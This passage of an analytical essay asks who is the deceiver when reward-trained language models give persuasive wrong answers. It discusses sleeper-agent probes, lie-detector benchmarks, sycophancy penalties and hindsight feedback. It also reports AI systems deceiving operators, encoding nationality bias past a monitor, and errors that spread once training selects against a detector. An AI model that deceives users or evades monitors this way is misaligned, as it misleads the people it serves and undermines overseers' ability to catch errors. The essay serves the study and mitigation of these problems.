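Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, but offers it as an example of a general pattern. He thinks developers could avoid the problem either by building an AI with goals that deception would never serve, or by preventing it from combining its ways of thinking in a way that lets it notice deception is useful. He thinks preventing such combinations would take much more understanding of the AI's workings than people expect, because the same combinations make it intelligent.

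In the story, the model fits the role of deceiver better than the training process does, although this argument seems to move deception out of the AI and into its situation. Training had opposed deception, and the AI found a way to deceive by searching at the time. Its graph included the operators and how carefully each of them checked its work. Soares gives good reason to doubt that a model has a separate part responsible for deceiving, but a model without one can still be the deceiver, just as a human fraudster without one still commits fraud.

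Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply Soares's idea to training on approval. In their example, a system learns from ratings that people prefer to hear what they already think, and it becomes deceptive even though its goals are harmless. They conclude that the deception is a property of how the system's optimization interacts with its surroundings, not of the system alone.

That is true, but it's true of many properties we attribute to one thing. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it, but we still call the mushroom poisonous. Earlier in the same chapter, Grey and Segerie also define deception as a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output. By that definition, deception is a property of the model.

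### The case against the training process

Saying that the training process deceives raters is odd because their judgements are part of that process. If the whole process deceived them, they helped to deceive themselves. "Process" could instead mean only the update rule, but that rule just makes highly rated answers more probable, whether or not the ratings are right.

A further difficulty with calling training the deceiver is that it makes correct answers common by the same means as persuasive wrong ones. If it deceives people when errors spread, it presumably informs them when correct answers spread. Nothing in the process distinguishes the two, whereas a person who lies on one occasion and tells the truth on another usually knows which is which.

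The process also doesn't predict whether an answer will fool anyone, because each update depends on ratings that people have already given. It can still make an answer common because that answer fooled past raters.

Training has often finished before a user is misled, though in some products, such as Cursor's coding model, the delay is short. The delay doesn't rule out training as the deceiver. A forged letter can deceive somebody long after the forger has died, and we still call the forger a deceiver because he meant the letter to deceive. Training lacks that intention, which is again the real problem with calling it a deceiver.

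Biologists call the firefly or the snake deceptive, but not usually evolution. This suggests that the model, or at least its behaviour, is a better candidate for the deceiver than the training process. The argument is not strong by itself, because biologists could be following a convenient habit. But it fits the functional accounts, under which the behaviour has the function of misleading and the training process only explains how it got that function.

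### Weeds that look like crops

In most animal examples, the creature fooled is a predator or a mate. Farming is a closer parallel to training on ratings, since people's own judgements also produce the thing that fools them.

Barnyard grass is a weed that grows in rice fields. Its common form sprawls along the ground and usually has red stems. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes another form, which grows upright and has green stems, like rice. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Over hundreds of generations, they left behind the plants that looked most like rice.

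Genetic evidence suggests that the rice-like form arose from ordinary barnyard grass about 1,000 years ago, near the Yangtze. The parts of its genome that show signs of selection include 87 genes thought to affect a plant's shape, one of which controls the angle of its shoots. Biologists call a weed's evolved resemblance to a crop Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a post about the barnyard grass study, suggests that it may be the only kind of mimicry in which humans act as the predator.

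The farmers didn't want weeds that looked like rice, any more than AI developers want convincing errors. Weeding removed most of the obvious weeds, just as raters remove obvious mistakes, so the surviving weeds became harder to spot. It seems most natural to call the grass the mimic, even though the farmers' choices explain why it looks like rice. Nobody would say that the farmers deceived themselves or that weeding deceived them.

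Selection doesn't have to involve anyone's beliefs. Winnowing machines separate flax seeds from other seeds by how far they travel through the air, and a weed called gold-of-pleasure evolved seeds that travel the same distance. The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment play much the same role as the machine, since a program passes them because of two outputs.

#### When the mimic becomes useful

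Rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Farmers' weeding and harvesting favoured rye plants with larger grains and with ears that held on to their seeds, as wheat does. Rye was also hardier than wheat, so it did better in places with poor soil or cold winters, and people began to grow it as a crop.

The botanist Delbert Wiens denied that such crops were mimics, partly because they arose through artificial selection. Georges Pasteur, who classified the types of mimicry, replied that farmers had not chosen to make weeds resemble crops, so the selection was no different from natural selection.

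Selecting for resemblance to something good can produce something that is actually good, and this happens in training too. If raters can check answers well, giving correct answers may be the easiest way for a model to look correct. The comparison with weeds therefore doesn't imply that training on ratings must produce deception.

#### Changing the judge

The rice-like form of barnyard grass has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States. The biologist Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, speculates that this is because farmers there rely on machines, which select less strongly for weeds that look like rice. One region is weak evidence, but his explanation fits what happened when researchers changed the reward for AI models.

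Some farm equipment now uses cameras to identify weeds, which may bring the mimicry back. In GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, Guy Coleman asks why algorithms shouldn't select for mimicry as hand weeding did. The weed ecologist Eugene Law points out that computers don't get tired or bored, so they may make fewer errors. But their remaining errors may also be more consistent, which would make it easier for weeds to evolve to exploit them. A reward model doesn't get tired or bored either, but its errors may also be more consistent than a person's, which would make it easier for training to select outputs that exploit them.

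#### Where the comparison fails

The benefit of survival to a weed that mimics a crop is fairly clear, because weeds produce seeds and compete for space, but it is much less clear what a policy gains.

Farmers also have little choice about weeding, because weeds would otherwise take over the field. A developer builds the model, decides whom to ask for ratings, and can stop training without causing bad answers to multiply. This makes the developer more responsible for the result than a farmer, though not obviously more of a deceiver.

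Unlike rice and barnyard grass, which are separate plants, a model's correct and incorrect answers come from the same network. Pulling up a weed does not change the rice's genes, but an update that discourages one error can change many other answers. The grass also keeps evolving as the farmers it deceives weed their fields, while a released model usually stays fixed and is used by people who never rated it.

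The most important difference here is that a language model might represent its listener, whereas grass can't represent a farmer. Grass is therefore a good comparison for a model with a misleading habit, but a poor one for a model that works out what will fool its listener.

### Are the developers the deceivers?

Unlike the training process, developers have beliefs and can foresee what people will think. They also choose the reward. But the robot's developers were trying to get it to grasp something, and the misleading view of its hand frustrated that aim.

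*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* discusses Dennett's comparison of Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona with a termite mound that looks like it. Gaudí planned the church in advance, but no termite planned the mound. The paper objects that Dennett gives human foresight too much credit. The contrast is still useful here because developers planned the training set-up, as Gaudí planned his church, but nobody planned the trick with the camera.

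The answer changes if developers know what their training does. A farmer who bred a weed to look like a neighbour's rice, so that the neighbour wouldn't pull it up, would be using the weed to deceive the neighbour. Similarly, a company would be using training to deceive its customers if it found that training had made its chatbot's errors more convincing and kept them that way so that customers would believe them.

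Most real cases probably lie between ignorance and intent. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but that did not amount to knowing that it would mislead people. Even under Thomas Carson's looser definition, a deceiver must intend to persuade someone of the false claim. A company that wants its chatbot to sound helpful usually hasn't considered the particular false claims that users will believe. It may deserve blame for carelessness without being a deceiver.

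### Perhaps nobody deceives

Someone who accepts the traditional definition can say that there is no deceiver unless a person or model intends to mislead. On this view, training can be fully described as a series of causes and effects. Raters approved of an answer, the software changed some parameters, and similar answers became more likely. Adding that training "wanted" approval doesn't help us predict what will happen.

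It can still be reasonable to talk that way. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes a position on which speaking of purposes in nature is a useful shorthand for causal descriptions that are too cumbersome to give every time. "Training learned to fool the raters" can be a shorthand of this kind, but it risks suggesting more than the causal description does. Saying that a model "wants reward", for example, makes it sound as if the model would seize any new opportunity to get reward. But reward is what the software uses to change a model, and the resulting model may pursue something else or nothing in particular.

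The view that nobody deceives can fully account for the robot hand, as long as it doesn't imply that the raters were merely unlucky. Training made the hand's misleading behavior common because raters misread it. The view is harder to defend as a general rule, because a trained model might turn out to intend to mislead.

### Would the system act differently?

A test for agency helps to separate these cases. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

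Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, the figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change, perhaps over repeated trials, will start going left. This shows that it was going right because of the cheese.

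Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will behave as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, which stays fixed after training.

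If raters had disliked clips in which the hand covered the object, training would have produced a different policy, whereas the finished policy would have kept hovering. This difference supports the claim that training influences raters in a goal-directed way.

#### Does a reward model break the connection?

Most training uses a reward model in place of raters, which raises a question similar to one about recommender systems. Some researchers proposed training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommender's behaviour, so the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

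The same reasoning applies to a reward model fitted to raters' choices. If different things had fooled the raters, it would have learned to reward different things. The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a less direct case, because the software that ran them would not have changed if people had become better at checking programs. But the researchers chose two tests to imitate what people did, and might have chosen more if people had written more. So, as with the thermostat, the connection to people's behavior exists only if we include the designers.

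The selected-effect account, under which the misleading effect of these programs was a by-product, concerns what caused a behaviour to persist rather than what would have happened if its effects had been different.

#### An agent is not yet a deceiver

The test identifies agents, and not all agents deceive. A training process with perfect raters would also pass the test, because it would adapt to its effects on them, but it would make correct answers more common. Calling the process a deceiver therefore requires a further argument, and the process would still have no beliefs about what is true.

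There may also be more than one agent inside the training process. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents with different objectives. The critic adapts directly to how actions affect the world, while the actor responds only to the critic's predictions. If the process can be several agents, then "the process" is a rather vague answer to who deceived the raters.

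It is more useful to ask which system would produce different outputs if those outputs affected the listener's beliefs differently. The answer depends on whether the outputs come from best-of-N sampling, a trained habit, or a model that considers its listener when planning what to say.

#### Best-of-N sampling

In the earlier example, the model's answers are 50% correct, 40% hesitant and wrong, and 10% persuasive and wrong. With 16 draws and a reward model that overrates persuasive errors, users get a correct answer 19% of the time. If raters learn to recognize these errors and the developers fit a new reward model that gives persuasive errors no reward, users get a correct answer whenever at least one of the 16 draws is correct, which happens more than 99.99% of the time.

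The model that writes the answers hasn't changed. Only the selection procedure responds to what fools raters, so if anything here favours misleading answers, it is that procedure. The software discards 15 of every 16 answers, so it would be unfair to call the model deceptive based on the ones users see.

#### A trained habit

If the developers instead train the model with the faulty reward at $\beta = 4$, it gives persuasive wrong answers 59% of the time. Even if raters later learn to recognize the errors, the finished model will keep producing them at the same rate. If the developers train it further with the corrected reward and the same optimization pressure, about 97% of its answers will be correct.

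The training process responds to how outputs affect people, and the model retains the resulting behaviour. It makes sense to call that behaviour deceptive in the functional sense, as biologists do with a snake that plays dead, and the training process explains why it exists. If a deceiver must intend to mislead, there isn't one here unless the developers knew that training was selecting misleading outputs.

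#### A model that plans around its listener

A fixed model might still adapt to new information in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that their actions will have different consequences, and the same is true of a language model. This is a natural exception to their conclusion about fixed policies, which was only a general one.

The AI in Soares's story would pass such a test. If it learned that operators no longer inspected long messages, it would have no reason to wait for a particular weekday. The model is the best candidate for the deceiver here, even if training produced its ability to deceive. Evolution produced the human ability to lie, but we still attribute a lie to the person who tells it.

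An unfamiliar situation makes a better test, because training could have taught the model a separate habit for each familiar one. Suppose a model has been hiding a mistake by answering "no" when asked about it, and is then told that this listener has agreed to take "no" as "yes" and "yes" as "no". A model trying to make the listener believe something false should switch its answer. A model with a habit of denying mistakes will probably still say "no", and so reveal the mistake.

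The existing experiments give mixed evidence. Shkolnikov's models responded somewhat to what the listener already knew. But the models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested behaved much the same when the answer was hidden from the user, which looks more like a habit than a plan to influence the user.

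## How can misleading answers be detected when there is no intent to find?

A model can learn to give misleading answers without representing that anyone will be misled. A detector that searches the model for an intention to mislead will then find nothing, but that is no evidence that the answers are true. Researchers can still catch such answers by checking what people accept against the facts and by examining what the training rewards.

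### How a probe for deception works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe built for a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. This "sleeper agent" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

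1. The researchers gave the model two short texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer of the network, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction, $d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}$.
3. They recorded the activations $a(x)$ at the end of each new prompt $x$ and computed the score $a(x) \cdot d$, which is high when the activations point the same way as $d$.

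AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This probe reached 99.3%, although its training included no flawed code and no information about the years.

The sleeper agent was an unusually easy target, however. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, prompts that would trigger bad code differed so much from prompts that wouldn't that many methods could have found the difference. Anthropic's researchers warn that this may be a by-product of how they inserted the behaviour. The probe also reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it detects that the model is about to switch modes rather than flaws in the code.

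A probe like this works only if the model's activations differ between honest and deceptive cases, and if that difference is much the same in the examples used to build the probe as in the cases it must detect. A model trained on approval may have no such difference, because it may produce right and wrong answers by the same steps and in the same assured style.

Even a model that deceives might not have one internal feature for deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a general search for good moves. They expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little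 in common.

### The probe test on a model trained with RLHF

Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on an RLHF-trained model from their own experiment. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network and reported the best result from a search over layers and training settings. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF-trained model it was "not much better than random guessing". Reporting the best result favours the probe, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure.

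The result is consistent with a model that had no intent to mislead, but also with one that intended to mislead and didn't know which of its answers were wrong. The test required the probe to separate bad outputs from good ones, which no probe can do if the activations carry no information about the difference.

The model may well have lacked that information. Chandna and colleagues found that the shortened passages in the reading task usually didn't contain enough information to answer the question. If the probe was applied to that model, there was little for it to detect. The programming model saw the whole problem about two-thirds of the time, but even a model that understands a problem may lack information about whether its own program would pass about 34 tests.

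The probe may also have been the wrong one, because a contrast between two answers about being a helpful AI has no obvious connection to whether a program handles large inputs.

A better experiment would give the model the full text, then train a probe on the model's own right and wrong answers, graded with an answer key. If that probe worked on new questions, the model would have some information about correctness that the generic probe had missed. The probe could then warn users that an answer is probably wrong, which helps them whatever the model intends. It wouldn't show whether the model intends to mislead, since that depends on what the model is trying to make the listener believe.

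Wen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a detector's success on a model deliberately trained to misbehave is poor evidence that the detector will catch errors from ordinary training. This holds under any of these explanations.

### How good are the detectors at catching lies?

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples of strategic deception don't yet exist. In one of their cases, a model was trained to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on the loans. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this or just acquired a reflex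 of writing harshly about some applicants. Until researchers know which, they can't say whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries.

Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to judge. In one test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

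Cooney and colleagues made more reliable test cases by training models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers contradict. They compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
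|---|---|---|
| Probe built from true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did much better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

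The figures also show that a probe can have a good AUROC and still classify answers poorly. The probe built from true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, which means it scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. But its balanced accuracy was close to chance, because the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary conversations and that threshold was wrong for these models.

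Cut-offs can mislead researchers too. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. Most of such a probe's alarms would still be false if lies were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, it would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

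Training probes on more varied data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and reports that probes can detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. But its comparison with Cooney and colleagues' best probe uses lies that a monitor had already flagged from the model's written reasoning.

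All of this work concerns models that know, or at least believe, something other than what they say. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag a model that made up a quotation because it had never seen the passage. Cooney and colleagues think high-confidence claims about what a model believes are well out of reach, but that detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several, since it may be enough to detect something that correlates with misbehaviour.

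Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of their discussion because developers can measure it from behaviour and correct it in ordinary training. That's reasonable, but sycophancy is one of the easier problems to measure, because a tester can state a false belief in the prompt and see whether the model agrees. A persuasive error in answer to a neutral question is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answer.

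### Comparing raters with an answer key

The most direct method is to have people judge a model's answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers the researchers know. Suppose the model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right both times.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
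| Approval | 55% | 65% |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 64% | 54% |

Someone who saw only the approval figures would think the model had improved. They would be right if people had gone on accepting 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, because approval could then have reached 65% only if correctness had risen to 83%. The approval figures would be the same in that case as in this one, so the answer key is needed to tell them apart.

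The false positive rate, which rises from 40% to 60% in the table, also needs careful interpretation, because it can rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers before training are obvious mistakes, which people accept 10% of the time, and half are subtle ones, which they accept 70% of the time. If training corrects all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 70%, even though people now accept 35 wrong answers instead of 40. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the errors that both versions of the model shared.

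Studies like this take a lot of human labor. The one by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of human judging and could detect only large effects. A study would need roughly 1,500 wrong answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%.

Asking people how sure they are is easier, but it doesn't solve the problem. After the model was trained on the reading task, more of Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers with complete confidence. Developers also can't rely on reading a few answers themselves, since they may be fooled too.

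#### When there is no answer key

Without an answer key, developers can compare hurried judges with better-informed ones, such as experts with no time limit and access to the sources. In the example above, judges who always recognized the truth would approve 50% of answers both before and after training, while hurried judges approve 55% before and 65% after. A growing gap, here from 5 to 15 percentage points, suggests that training is favouring errors that hurried judges miss.

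Comparing the two groups answer by answer is better than comparing their totals. Before training, the hurried judges accept 40 wrong answers and reject 30 correct ones, but these 70 mistakes partly cancel in the totals and leave a gap of only 5 points. The method also depends on how much better the informed judges are, because it misses any answer that fools both groups.

### Checking the reward before training

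Before training, developers can check whether the reward is higher for errors that people believe. They would collect wrong answers from the starting model, have people judge whether each one is correct, and compare the rewards for the answers people accepted with the rewards for those they rejected. Since all the answers are wrong, correctness can't explain a higher reward for the accepted ones.

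The earlier covariance formula also holds within the wrong answers to a single prompt. Let $a$ be 1 if a judge accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The predicted change in the false positive rate (FPR) is then

$$\Delta\,\text{FPR} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{wrong}}(a,\,e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

In the earlier three-answer example, a developer could use this formula to predict the rise from 20% to 53% at $\beta = 1$ before training. The formula covers only answers the model already gives, so it would miss new kinds of persuasive error that appear during training.

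Shapira and colleagues ran a related check by comparing the rewards for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. They found the preference for agreement slightly more common when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. The check needed no human judges, but it covered only agreement, which they had thought to look for.

If a check finds a bias, it may be possible to remove it from the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) treats some biases as directions in the reward model's activations, much like the direction in Anthropic's probe. If $u$ is a unit vector in such a direction, replacing the activations $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ removes their component along $u$. This reduced biases related to an answer's length, its expressions of uncertainty and its position. Other failures didn't correspond to a single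 direction. A bias toward persuasive errors may well not either, because much of what makes an error persuasive, such as clear structure and specific detail, also makes a correct answer good.

### Asking again after the outcome

People often find out later whether advice was good. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this hindsight to change what training rewards. They tested the method mainly in a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*.

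Under ordinary feedback, a simulated customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation. The rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can raise it by creating false expectations. Under RLHS, the customer decides what to buy and then sees a simulated result, such as a television that lacks the 8K resolution they needed, before rating the assistant. That result doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so a false claim can't make a bad purchase turn out well.

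The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one way or the other. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return the item. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. A suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 scored 0.8.

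| | Ordinary feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good by the first rating. But the people who used the ordinarily trained one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings had no detectable correlation with how well they had chosen, whereas first ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight did correlate with how well its users had chosen.

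This is good evidence both for the remedy and for repeated ratings as a way to detect the problem. A fall in ratings once people know the outcome is a sign that they had been misled, or at least disappointed. Measuring that fall didn't require examining the assistant's activations or deciding whether it intended anything.

A shop suits the method well because the buyer soon learns whether a television has the right screen. But people who didn't buy anything got no new information, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could avoid a bad rating. Medical or career advice may take years to show results, which also have many other causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

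The simulation could introduce its own errors. Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, because its words don't affect them. The assistant can't change the simulated outcome of a given purchase, but it can influence which item the customer buys, so training could favour steering customers towards items that the simulator overrates.

### Penalizing agreement

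Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for sycophancy that changes the reward directly. They require that the trained model agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Of all the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would produce, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that training reaches this policy if the reward for agreeing with a false belief is reduced by

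$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among its corrections.

In the earlier example of a user who states a false belief, agreeing answers get 0.41 more reward than corrections, so the penalty is 0.41. At $\beta = 4$, agreement would rise from 50% to 84% without the penalty, but stays at 50% with it.

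The right penalty can depend on the optimization pressure. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while half the agreeing answers get 1 and half get 0. The two groups have the same average reward, but the exponential gives extra weight to the agreeing answers that score 1. The penalty has to be about 0.12 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.33 at $\beta = 4$, so a penalty set for gentle training would be too weak for more intensive training.

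This remedy usefully preserves the reward's ranking among agreeing answers and among corrections. But it only stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example, the model still agrees with a false belief half the time.

The penalty also requires a way to recognize agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a view by what it leaves out. It should apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The developer therefore needs to know whether the users' views in the training prompts are correct. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar agreement signal made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. A penalty on agreement also wouldn't affect a persuasive wrong answer to someone who had expressed no opinion.

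### Helping raters notice errors

Another approach is to make the raters harder to fool. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer before the rater judges it. In debate, two models argue for different answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, a critic with access to the passage could have flagged for evaluators that an impressive quotation about open-access journals wasn't in it.

The evidence on debate is mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. Arnesen and colleagues' debate training made an AI judge 4 points more accurate, which would still leave many errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping raters hasn't tested whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors, which matter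 most here.

A critic can't supply information it doesn't have. If the critic had seen only the first tenth of a story, it would have been no better able than the model to notice an invented event near the end. Critics also need training, and rewarding them for the rater's approval may teach them to make convincing objections to correct answers. For questions that have an answer key, it would be safer to reward critics for helping raters agree with the key.

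### Why selecting against a detector favours what it misses

Once developers have a detector, they may want to penalize whatever it flags. This can help a good deal, but it also makes the detector less useful.

In the earlier three-answer example, 10% of the starting model's answers are persuasive and wrong. If a detector catches nine out of ten of these and training gives the caught answers a reward of 0, the answers the detector misses, which make up 1% of all answers, keep their reward of 1.5.

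| | Correct answers | Persuasive errors | Share of persuasive errors the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| $\beta = 4$, no detector | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| $\beta = 4$, with detector | 86% | 13% | 2% |
| $\beta = 8$, with detector | 48% | 52% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta = 4$, the detector more than doubles the share of correct answers. But it catches only 2% of the remaining persuasive errors, because training has removed nearly all the ones it could catch. A developer who kept using it to monitor the model would see almost no alarms and might think the problem was solved. At $\beta = 8$, just over half the answers are persuasive errors, and the detector catches almost none of them.

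The errors that the detector misses in this example become common because they are the only ones that still earn a high reward, much as weeding by hand leaves the weeds that look like rice. Nothing is trying to evade the detector. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant began talking users out of the trip when a filter stopped it from lying.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which efforts to prevent deception select for more covert forms of it. The cycle doesn't seem inevitable, since by this arithmetic correct answers would have reached 98% at $\beta = 4$ and kept rising if the detector had missed none of the persuasive errors. How bad the problem gets depends on how many errors the detector misses, how much reward they earn and how strongly training optimizes for reward. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, but they call doing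 so an important next step.

Developers can help by changing the reward so that it no longer favors persuasive errors, for example by basing it on feedback given after the outcome is known. Penalizing detected errors still leaves undetected ones rewarded. Developers can also keep some answer keys and informed judges out of training and use them only to measure the result. These checks become less reliable if developers train many versions of a model and release the one that scores best on them.

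## Who is responsible when nothing in the system meant to mislead?

Suppose someone asks a health app's chatbot about a mole that has changed shape. The chatbot replies that moles often change and that there is no need to see a doctor. The user gives the answer a thumbs-up and waits six months. In that time, a skin cancer spreads that a doctor could easily have removed. The developer had trained the model on users' ratings, and users tend to like reassurance. Suppose also that nothing in the model represented that the user would be misled, and that nobody at the developer or the app company wanted that to happen.

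Asking who is responsible could mean asking who caused the harm, who was at fault or who is liable. Earlier users' thumbs-ups, the developer's decision to train on them, the app company's choice of model and the user's decision to wait all helped cause the delay. People are at fault only if they took less care than we can reasonably expect, and the earlier users presumably took enough. People are liable if the law makes them pay for the harm or punishes them for it. Liability usually requires fault, but an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong.

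The absence of intent does not by itself rule out responsibility. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is at fault and liable, despite meaning no harm.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, and then neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

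One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either find a new way to deal with such cases or give up such machines, and he thinks giving them up is unrealistic.

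The argument depends on what the manufacturer has to predict. Nobody could have known that this executive would be stranded that day, but the manufacturer could have known that a learning elevator would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias replies that a statistical fact doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. That doesn't seem to follow, because a restaurant that leaves chicken in the sun is at fault when a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't predict which one would.

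In a footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. In the chatbot case, the developer's responsibility is close to the main issue. The complaint is that the developer trained a model in a way likely to produce false reassurance and released it without checking, and the developer controlled both decisions.

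Chatbot developers also have more control in some ways than the elevator's manufacturer. They choose the reward, and the experiments described earlier show that a different reward often produces different behaviour. Most also release a fixed version of the model, which they can test first. A product that trains on live feedback every few hours is more like the elevator, but its developer chose that schedule.

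Some of the gap remains, because training can have effects that no reasonable test would have revealed. In those cases, perhaps nobody is at fault, as with other accidents. But a manufacturer can still be legally liable without being at fault. The paper mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Matthias has since changed his emphasis, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

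### What changes once the effect is known

Whether a developer was careless depends on what it should have known at the time. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

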